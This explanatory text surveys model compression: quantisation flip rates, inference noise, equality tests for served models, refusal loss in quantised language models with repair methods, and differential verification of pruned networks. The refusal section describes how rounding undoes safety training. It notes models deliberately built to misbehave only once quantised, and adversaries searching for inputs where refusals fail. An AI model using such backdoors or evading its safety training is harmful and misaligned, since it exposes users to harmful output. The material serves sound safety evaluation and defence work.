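The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Each cell shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the flip rate. GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes are post-training quantisation methods.

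| Model | GPTQ, 8-bit | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.08 / 0.60% | −0.30 / 4.15% | −0.58 / 8.26% | −0.62 / 7.50% | −1.51 / 10.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.07 / 0.43% | −0.10 / 3.35% | −0.14 / 6.49% | −0.15 / 6.36% | −1.31 / 8.09% |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.01 / 0.26% | −0.55 / 3.32% | −0.45 / 4.26% | −0.76 / 4.05% | −0.78 / 5.65% |
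| Yi 6B | +0.15 / 1.40% | 0.00 / 3.62% | −1.53 / 9.36% | −1.00 / 7.66% | −2.07 / 10.90% |
| Yi 34B | +0.03 / 1.05% | +0.05 / 2.51% | −1.71 / 7.05% | −0.68 / 4.47% | −1.57 / 7.44% |

The flip rate depends on the quantisation method as well as the number of bits. At 8 bits, GPTQ rounds only the weights, while bitsandbytes also rounds the activations and causes several times as many flips. SmoothQuant, which also rounds both, flipped 13.62% of answers from Llama 2 7B.

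Flips were more common when the model had to reason in several steps. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, 8-bit quantisation flipped 14.3% of answers from Llama 2 70B but lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The highest rate in the study, 31.7%, came from a 4-bit version of Cohere's Command R+, but that version also lost 19 points of accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the problem.

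Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, here the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 on correct answers and 0.434 on incorrect ones, so rounding changed the incorrect answers more easily. The 4-bit bitsandbytes version changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Since the model started with 63% accuracy, about 3.2% of all questions went from right to wrong and 4.9% had a wrong answer that changed. About half of those changed wrong answers became right, which nearly made up for the losses.

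Dutta and colleagues also argue that flips predict worse performance in conversation. On MT-Bench, 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten, Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits, but Llama 2 13B rose from 6.52 to 6.81. Dutta and colleagues attribute gains in the smaller models to grading noise, but the same noise could explain some of the losses.

### Recent models and the noise of inference

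Dutta and colleagues did not measure how many answers would change if they ran the original model again. Even if a language model always picks its most probable next word, its output can vary, because computers round intermediate sums and the order of addition can therefore affect the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers (*LLM-42*, 2026). A small difference can then change a word, and every later word depends on it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminates the variation in accuracy across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, but most models run at 16 bits or fewer.

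*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measures this noise and the effect of quantisation on the same questions. It tests two Cloudflare models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that choose one option from a fixed list. The table shows the share of 2,400 decisions that changed. Each quantised version is compared with a 16-bit version in the same program for running language models, either vLLM or llama.cpp.

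| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0% | 0% |
| Restart of vLLM, depending on number format | 0% to 0.83% | 0% to 0.92% |
| Different program, both at 16 bits | 0.25% to 0.33% | 0.54% to 0.67% |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| 8-bit integers (Q8_0) | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| 4-bit, llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
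| 4-bit, vLLM (NVFP4) | 5.79% | 5.67% |

Quantisation to 4 bits changed far more decisions than any other source. At 8 bits the gap was smaller, and Q8_0 changed only slightly more decisions than the noisiest restart. Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted before the analysis that FP8 would not differ significantly from a 16-bit restart, but FP8 changed 51 of the 9B model's decisions and the restart changed none.

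On the full set of 31,275 questions, the 4-bit Q4_K_M version of the 27B model answered 1,000 differently from the original. Of these answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The compressed model therefore got six fewer questions right, which lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

The noise estimates are less certain than the quantisation effects. All the measurements come from one device and two related models, and most are based on a single restart. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the NVFP4 version of the 27B model a third time, it differed from the second run on 4 decisions and from the first on 22.

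Other software can be much noisier. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B with a 32-bit reference on 500 prompts. Ordinary 16-bit formats changed the most probable next token on 0.6% to 1.8% of prompts, and storing the weights in FP8 changed it on 4.4%. Switching to an attention routine that rounds an intermediate result to 16 bits changed it on 8.0%. A flip rate should therefore be compared with a control run on the same software. *Exact on Paper* (2026) uses such controls to test individual features of the serving software, and measures noise from restarts and noise from scheduling separately.

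Individual changes matter even when their effects on accuracy cancel out, for example when the model is judging other models' answers. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of the judgements made by Qwen2.5-7B, but accuracy moved by only 0.07 points because 94 changes went in one direction and 96 in the other. The paper reports that 37.6% of judgements changed for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

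A low flip rate can also mislead. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, found no flips in two small models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even after quantisation to 2 bits. Both models answered "true" to every question at every precision, so their accuracy was always 62.2%, the share of questions whose correct answer is "true".

Qamar and colleagues therefore also measured the total variation distance between the original and quantised models' probabilities for the next token. For distributions P and Q it is

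TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B had similar flip rates on MMLU, 2.48% and 2.94%, but distances of 0.055 and 0.221. The model scored only 32% on that test, where guessing would give 25%, so its flip rates say little about questions it can answer.

### What a sample without disagreements can establish

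Suppose a developer runs the original and compressed models on n inputs and finds no disagreement. If the models disagree on a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that n independent draws miss every disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0003, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of samples of this size would contain at least one disagreement. Up to 300 answers per million could still change, and lowering the bound to one per million would take 3 million test inputs without a disagreement. A single disagreement in 10,000 inputs would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

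Blagojevich and Sunderland give a bound of 0.15% for the llama.cpp restarts, which changed none of 2,400 decisions. The rule of three gives 0.125%. Their bound is slightly higher because they calculated a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

The calculation assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose two models disagree only on questions in one dialect, which make up 1 in 10,000 test questions. A test of 10,000 questions has a 37% chance of including none of them. If the product launches in a region where 5% of questions use that dialect, the disagreement rate becomes 5%, more than 160 times the bound.

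A shift towards harder questions has a similar effect. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) applies the margin rule to probabilities. If m(X) is the margin on a random input X and r(X) is the largest change that quantisation makes to any class's probability, then for any t > 0

Pr[answer changes] ≤ Pr[m(X) ≤ 2t] + E[r(X)]/t.

Both terms depend on which inputs are common. The original version of Blagojevich and Sunderland's 9B model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, but these accounted for 86% of the answer changes under NVFP4. That works out at a change rate of about 24% on these uncertain questions and 0.8% on the rest. If uncertain questions made up half of all traffic and the two rates stayed the same, the overall change rate would rise from 4.6% to about 12%.

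Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of a shift in the data by adding artificial corruption to the ImageNet photographs. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on clean images, 5.4 on brightened ones and 16.9 on images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

Even if the input distribution stays the same, an adversary can search for rare inputs on which the networks differ. If 10,000 random draws from the 10²³⁶ or more images within one grey level of an MNIST digit show no disagreement, the 0.03% bound still allows about 3 × 10²³² images on which the networks differ. An attacker needs only one and can search where the margin is small. Any certificate that covers only a proportion of inputs has the same limitation. This matters especially for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, where people deliberately search for exceptions.

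### Statistical tests of equality

Some tests compare the models' accuracy rather than how often their answers agree. The exact McNemar test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If compression has no effect on accuracy, each of these questions is equally likely to be a gain or a loss for the compressed model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) found that this test can detect drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

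The 27B model's Q4_K_M version had 436 losses and 430 gains, a split well within chance, so the test would raise no concern even though 1,000 answers changed. In the same format, the 9B model had 527 losses and 413 gains. A fair coin tossed 940 times would produce a split at least this lopsided in only about one of 10,000 trials.

Comparing answers one by one does not work when a model's output is sampled at random. If a model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, two runs of the same model give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The tester has to compare the distributions of answers instead.

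Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem for customers who can query a model over the internet but cannot inspect it. The customer collects one set of responses from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model. The test they favour uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of responses within each set to the similarity between the sets:

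MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent responses from one model, y and y′ are independent responses from the other, and k measures how similar two responses are. If k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, and the first model answers A 60% of the time and the second 50%, with both otherwise answering B, then the average of k is 0.52 within the first model, 0.50 within the second and 0.50 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.02. It would be zero if the models had the same distribution. To judge whether an observed value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the responses between the two sets many times, recompute MMD² each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed value.

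Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten responses per prompt, so it detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a watermark, about three times in four. In 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed detectably from Meta's released weights. The test does not identify the cause of a difference, which could be quantisation, different software or an undisclosed modification, and it does not show that the responses were worse.

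*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three unofficial resellers of commercial models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model, since the test covers only the sampled prompts. A pass can also mean that the sample was too small. With enough responses, the test could report a difference between two copies of the same model because of rounding noise alone. For evidence that a compressed model is close enough to the original, a developer has to choose a tolerable difference in advance and test whether the true difference is smaller, as the 3/n bound does for the rate of disagreement.

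## Refusal of harmful requests in quantised language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. This safety training comes after a model has learned language from a huge body of text, and *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as making relatively small changes to the weights. Quantisation rounds the weights, which also changes them slightly, so it could undo part of the safety training.

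After quantisation, a model's new correct answers on ordinary questions can offset its new mistakes, but refusing one more request does not make up for answering a harmful one. The evidence suggests that models usually still refuse harmful requests after quantisation to 5 bits or more. At 4 bits, some models keep nearly all their refusals while others lose most of them, and the usual quality measures can miss this loss.

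### GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to compensate for the error on a calibration set. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.36 and 0.56, the step size is 0.1, and the two inputs are always equal in the calibration set. On the input (1, 1), the original sum is 0.92. Plain rounding gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. GPTQ rounds the first weight up by 0.04 to 0.4, lowers the second by the same amount to 0.52, and rounds that to 0.5. The sum is 0.9, so the error is 0.02 instead of 0.08.

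GPTQ's compensation for rounding errors can make outputs less accurate on inputs that differ from its calibration data. For the input (1, −1), the original weights and the plainly rounded weights both give −0.2, but GPTQ's weights give −0.1. Calibration sets often consist of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, so the compensation may also make outputs less accurate on harmful requests.

Activation-aware weight quantisation (AWQ) also uses calibration data. It finds the weights that multiply large activations, scales them up before rounding and scales the activations down to match, so that these weights lose less precision.

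GGUF is the file format llama.cpp uses. Its common versions divide the weights into small blocks, give each block its own scale, and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The number in a name such as Q5_K_M gives the approximate bits per weight.

### Models that keep their quality and lose their refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) measured quality and safety on the same 51 versions of six language models, which range from about 1 billion to 7 billion weights. The versions include GGUF files from 16 bits down to 2, as well as six 4-bit GPTQ versions and five 4-bit AWQ versions. The safety tests covered harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal), truthfulness and social bias.

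Kadadekar calls a quantised version a hidden danger if

change in quality ≥ −2 points and change in refusal rate ≤ −10 points,

both relative to the 16-bit version or the most precise one available. A near-hidden danger may lose up to 5 points of quality. The table lists every version that met either rule, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer.

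| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
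| Mistral 7B | Q2_K (near-hidden) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions lost safety in a way that an ordinary quality check would miss. Two more, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, also lost quality, so such a check would have caught them. By elimination, the two that Kadadekar's checks did not reject appear to be the versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

None of the 16 GGUF versions with 5 bits or more met either rule, and their refusal rates, as scored by an automated judge, changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. None of the six Q4_K_M versions met either rule, although Kadadekar rejected one of them after further safety checks. Q4_K_M uses about as many bits as AWQ and GPTQ, so bit width alone does not explain the losses.

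A developer can't infer how quantisation changes a model's safety from how it changes the model's quality. Kadadekar correlated 36 pairs of quality and safety measures separately for each model. Every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. Each correlation covers only a handful of versions of a model, so some of the signs may be due to chance.

### How reliable the measured losses are

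Kadadekar worked alone and tested no model above the 7-billion class, so the results say little about the largest systems. The number of prompts also limits their precision. Every refusal change in the table is a multiple of 1/220, which suggests that each rate comes from 220 prompts, although the paper gives only the total for all the safety tests, 468. On that basis, the GPTQ version of Mistral 7B refused 27 fewer prompts than the original. If no prompt changed in the other direction, the standard error is

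√(27 − 27²/220) / 220 ≈ 2.2 percentage points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 17 points. Any newly refused prompts would widen it. The loss is probably real, but it may be smaller than the 10 points the rule requires. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B refused 150 fewer prompts, far too many for chance to explain.

The result for 5 bits and above is also uncertain. Even if the 16 versions were independent, finding no hidden danger among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. The uncertainty is greater than this because the versions come from only six models.

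Measured refusal rates depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them both by matching typical phrases and by having a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge each answer. The two methods differed by 65 points on one version of Mistral 7B. The table seems to use the phrase counts, because the largest changes in Gemma's counts were smaller, at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. For Q3_K_S, no change in Gemma's counts exceeded 8.2 points, so the Llama version in the table would not meet the rule under those counts.

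A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling did not change the category of any of the ten versions. But both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes, for example on answers that open with a warning and then give the harmful information.

The software is another possible cause. The GGUF files ran in one program, while the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in two others. If the programs formatted prompts differently, that could have affected refusals and quality, in addition to any effect of rounding. This is worth checking because an 8-point rise in quality after rounding to 4 bits is surprising. Running each model at 16 bits in the AWQ and GPTQ software would show how much of the change came from quantisation.

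Liu and colleagues found a smaller loss in one larger model, Llama 3 8B. On harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the share of harmful answers rose from 10.7% to 21.0% with 4-bit weights, and to 25.7% with activations also at 4 bits. Average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell from 67.8% to 65.3% and 56.0% respectively. The drop in accuracy was therefore some sign of the rise in harmful answers in this model, especially when both weights and activations were rounded.

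### Quantising the stored attention state

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, the key and the value, which the model uses when processing later tokens to determine which earlier parts of the text matter. The model stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations the cache can take up more memory than anything else, so operators often quantise it without quantising the weights.

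Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. The table shows this share on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench for seven of the models, and their perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | Refusals lost at 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits | Perplexity at 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits |
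|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.52 | 44,985 | 69,767 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.22 | 5.37 | 7.04 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 5.30 | 5.45 | 6.66 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.86 | 7.50 | 62.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.43 | 7.18 | 30.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.73 | 7.85 | 11.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.71 | 4.09 | 13.47 |

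The bit width at which refusal collapses varies between models. On a smaller set of prompts, Qwen2.5 7B lost 5 of 18 refusals at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. Gemma 2 9B lost almost none at 3 bits and nearly all of them at 2.

Xu and colleagues argue that refusal collapses without a noticeable rise in perplexity. The worst early case does not fit this, because the perplexity of Qwen2.5 7B had risen to 1,803 at 6 bits, which anyone measuring it would have noticed. Their main example is Mistral 7B, which at 4 bits stopped refusing 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. However, it lost 50 refusals and gained 44 among 520 requests, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. Because quantisation barely changed how many requests Mistral refused, this would not count as a hidden danger under Kadadekar's rule.

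Yi 1.5 9B at 3 bits is a better example of a drop in refusals that quality measures could miss. Its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its perplexity rose by about a quarter.

Most of these results come from simulated rounding, and models can lose more refusals in real software. Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5 7B in vLLM with its cache in 8-bit floating point. The model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% in the 8-bit simulation.

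### Why some models might lose refusals first

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to outlier channels. A channel is one position in the key or value vector, and a few channels vary far more than the rest. Suppose an outlier channel spans 30 units and a channel that matters for refusal spans 1. Four bits divide a range into 15 steps, so if the two channels share a scale, each step is 2 units. This is larger than the refusal channel's entire range, so rounding erases most of its information. If the refusal channel had its own scale, each step would be 1/15 of a unit.

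To test this, Xu and colleagues quantised one layer at a time to find the most sensitive one, then compared the two ways of scaling it:

reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with a scale per channel) / (refusals lost with one shared scale).

Separate scales prevented all the losses at that layer in Gemma 2 9B, 87.5% of them in DeepSeek 7B, 54.5% in Qwen2.5 7B and 50% in Yi 1.5 9B. This is good evidence that outliers cause much of the damage.

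The theory also predicts that in some models refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, so separate scales would prevent less than 30% of the losses. None of the eleven models is of this kind. The theory also could not easily explain why such a model would lose refusals at all, since a shared scale already suits its outlier channels.

Kadadekar looked for internal warning signs in 17 versions of the six models and found almost none. One probe measured the refusal direction, a pattern of activations that earlier research found determines whether a model refuses. Its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every quantised version, whether or not refusals had collapsed. Another probe identified the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but the ratio did not distinguish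 dangerous versions from the rest.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues measure behaviour, using the refusals that a model loses when they quantise part of it, whereas Kadadekar uses probes to try to predict behaviour from the model's internal state. The refusal signal can also weaken without changing direction. If its activation shrinks from (10, 0) to (4, 0), the cosine similarity between the two is still 1, although the signal may no longer be strong enough to trigger a refusal. Kadadekar did not measure the signal's strength and suggests doing so in future work. One study also quantised weights, while the other quantised the cache.

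Kadadekar had more success with the wording of refusals. Models that refused less also tended to lose their stock opening phrases and to give longer, more varied refusals. An index of four such features flagged all ten dangerous versions and cleared 23 of the other 35. Kadadekar set its weights and thresholds on the same data and says other users would have to recalibrate it. The index saves little work, because a tester who has collected a model's answers to harmful requests can count the refusals instead.

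### When refusal survives or appears to improve

Several models kept their safety behaviour with a 4-bit cache. Qwen2.5 72B refused 99.0% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 98.8% at 16 bits, and its refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 66.9% to 69.4%. At both precisions, it refused 3.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set that includes innocent questions with alarming wording. Gemma 2 9B was similarly stable.

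A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.6% of the HarmBench requests, up from 65.3%, but it also refused 30.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 7.6%. Because the model refused more requests of both kinds, testing it only on harmful ones would have been misleading.

These experiments used quantisation without pruning, and a model's response to one is a poor predictor of its response to the other. Liu and colleagues scored each layer of a model with two pruning methods, SNIP and WANDA, and compared the scores with how much quantising that layer harmed safety. The rankings often differed. A developer who uses pruning scores to choose which layers to protect may therefore miss some of the layers where quantisation does the most harm.

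### Unlearned information that returns

Quantisation can reverse unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget private or dangerous information. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the information they had supposedly unlearned.

Rounding could reverse unlearning by erasing small changes to the weights, just as it can erase a small change to an input. If a weight rounds to the same value before and after unlearning, quantisation removes the change. Unlearning methods that change the weights as little as possible, to avoid damaging other abilities, may therefore be the easiest to reverse.

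The same process could undo safety training, but it does not explain the worst losses. Wee and colleagues scored models on SafetyBench, a test of knowledge about safety. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.3 before its instruction and safety training and 62.6 after it. Simple rounding of the weights and activations to 4 bits lowered the score to 37.5, well below 50.3, so it did more damage than undoing the training would have.

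As Kadadekar notes, researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantised.

### Repairs during quantisation

The simplest repair is to use a few more bits where they most affect refusals. Xu and colleagues kept the cache of the first two layers of Qwen2.5 7B at 16 bits and the rest at 4. This reduced the share of refusals lost from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For Gemma 2 9B at 2 bits, they gave each group of 64 channels its own scale, which reduced the share lost from 91.8% to 2.7%.

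Their diagnostic takes about 35 minutes of computation per model to choose between such repairs. In the eight models with substantial losses, the chosen repair prevented 52% to 98% of the loss. The extra memory required also varies by model. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits, which raised cache memory by 47%.

Standard post-training quantisation tries to reproduce the original outputs, and Wee and colleagues argue that this gives no special weight to safety. Their method also uses the model as it was before instruction and safety training, and minimises

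L = KL(aligned ‖ quantised) − α × KL(pre-trained ‖ quantised).

Each KL divergence compares two models' predictions for the next token. The first term pulls the quantised model towards the aligned one and covers only the 500 tokens to which the aligned model assigns the highest probability. The second term pushes the quantised model away from the pre-trained one and covers only the 500 tokens on which the aligned and pre-trained models differ most. The best setting of α was 0.75.

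The table gives SafetyBench scores with weights and activations quantised to 4 bits. OSTQuant, the best of the existing methods tested, uses the same framework without the push away from the pre-trained model.

| Model | Aligned, 16 bits | OSTQuant, 4 bits | Wee and colleagues, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

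The new objective recovered about half the loss in Llama 3.1, most of the small loss in Llama 2 and a tenth of the loss in Qwen2. It took 26 minutes on Llama 2 7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. The gains are uncertain because the score on Llama 3.1 ranged from 58.1 to 60.1 as α varied, without a steady trend, and the reported result is the highest. SafetyBench tests whether a model recognises unsafe content, not whether it refuses to produce it. Wee and colleagues tested refusal with AdvBench on Qwen2 7B, and report that their method resisted jailbreaks better than the alternatives.

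Their objective does not aim for equivalence with the original model, because it can reward the quantised model for refusing more often. Suppose that, in reply to a harmful request, the aligned model begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, while the pre-trained model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the quantised model copies the aligned one exactly, L is −0.56. If it lowers "Sure" to 0.01, L falls to −1.43, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Wee and colleagues state in an appendix that a perfect copy of the aligned model gives the lowest possible loss in the version with α = 1 and no restriction on tokens, but this example contradicts that. It may also help explain why perplexity rose to 69,031 when they tried that version.

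Further training on a new task often weakens a model's refusals, especially if the new data contain harmful examples, but quantisation can also help restore them. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear classifier on each layer of the original aligned model to separate the activations of harmless and harmful prompts. It then chooses quantisation settings that reproduce the activations of harmless prompts and push those of harmful prompts to the side of the boundary classified as harmful.

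In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained further on data in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful. Averaged over five such mixtures, the harmful score, for which lower is safer, was 37.3% without a repair and 7.6% after 8-bit quantisation with an added safety term. Average task accuracy was 47.9% and 47.2%, respectively. This shows that a quantised model can be safer than its full-precision version, but the improvement comes from the safety term and the harmful prompts that guide it. It doesn't show that the method would restore refusals lost to 4-bit rounding.

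### Repairs before and after quantisation

Liu and colleagues strengthen the model before anyone quantises it. They first give it 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a short second stage that tests random changes to the weights. If f is the safety loss, θ the weights, v a random direction and β a small number, the update follows the estimate

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v.

This compares the loss at nearby settings of the weights, so it favours settings where small changes, such as rounding, raise the loss only slightly. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that Llama 3 8B answered harmfully, according to the benchmark's own classifier.

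| | Unquantised | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After extra safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| After the second stage | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra safety training. The figures are consistent with about 300 prompts, so the second stage's drop from 14.7% to 12.3% amounts to about seven requests. With another classifier, Llama Guard 3, the second stage's drop was larger, from 25.0% to 17.7%. But under that classifier the unquantised model gave harmful answers to only 5.7% of requests, so even after the full repair, the rate with both weights and activations quantised was about three times as high.

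Chen and colleagues introduced Q-resafe in 2025, a method that retrains a model after quantisation to restore its safety behaviour. According to Xu and colleagues, Chen's team also found consistent safety losses across 66 quantised models. Wee and colleagues object that Q-resafe needs specially prepared data and works only when activations stay at higher precision and some weights get more bits than others, which loses some of the savings from quantisation. They propose a rival method but left Q-resafe out of their main comparison, so their experiments do not establish which method preserves more refusals.

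## Proving that a pruned network agrees with the original

Testing a compressed model on sampled inputs, however many, does not show how it behaves on the rest. For small networks, a verification program can sometimes prove that the pruned network's scores stay within ε of the original's on every input in a chosen region. The largest network in the experiments described here has about 10,000 neurons, far fewer than any language model. Many verification attempts end with a counterexample or no answer, even when pruning has barely changed the network's accuracy.

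The main example is VeryDiff, a tool that Teuber and colleagues built to compare pairs of ReLU networks. It bounds the difference between the two networks directly instead of bounding each network separately and comparing the results.

### Tracking the difference

Suppose the original network computes 1.00x and the pruned and retrained one computes 0.98x, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The first output lies between −1 and 1, and the second between −0.98 and 0.98. Based on these ranges alone, the first output could be 1 while the second is −0.98, a difference of 1.98. But both networks receive the same x, so their outputs differ by 0.02x, which is at most 0.02, and the bound from the separate ranges is 99 times too large.

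Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced differential verification in 2020 to avoid this loss. Their tool, ReluDiff, carries a bound on the difference through both networks, layer by layer. Let x be the activations entering a layer of the original network and y the corresponding activations in the pruned one. If the layers have weights W and W′ and biases b and b′, then

(Wx + b) − (W′y + b′) = W(x − y) + (W − W′)y + (b − b′).

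The first term is the difference carried forward from earlier layers, and the other two are the difference this layer adds. If W and W′ are nearly equal, this layer adds little even when the activations are large.

A ReLU can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign, so ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) always lies between 0 and x − y. VeryDiff distinguishes nine cases, depending on whether each neuron's input is always positive, always negative or possibly either within the region. If both inputs are always positive, the difference passes through unchanged. If one input is always negative, that neuron outputs zero and the difference depends only on the other neuron. The remaining three cases, in which at least one input could have either sign and neither is always negative, need a new approximation.

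The table follows the example through a ReLU and then through a layer that multiplies by 2.0 in the original network and by 1.9 in the pruned one.

| Stage | Difference allowed by separate ranges | Tracked difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | −1.98 to 1.98 | −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| After the ReLU | −0.98 to 1 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 |
| After multiplying | −1.862 to 2 | −0.04 to 0.138 | 0 to 0.138 |

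In the last row, the tracked bound comes from the layer formula. The old difference contributes 2.0 × 0.02 = 0.04 at most, and the change in the weight contributes 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098.

### Zonotopes and splitting

VeryDiff uses a more precise description than plain ranges. It writes each neuron's value as

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ,

where c and the g's are fixed numbers and each e can vary between −1 and 1. The first few e's stand for the inputs. A set of such formulas describes a shape known as a zonotope. Its bounds are easy to read off, since the value can move from c by at most |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|.

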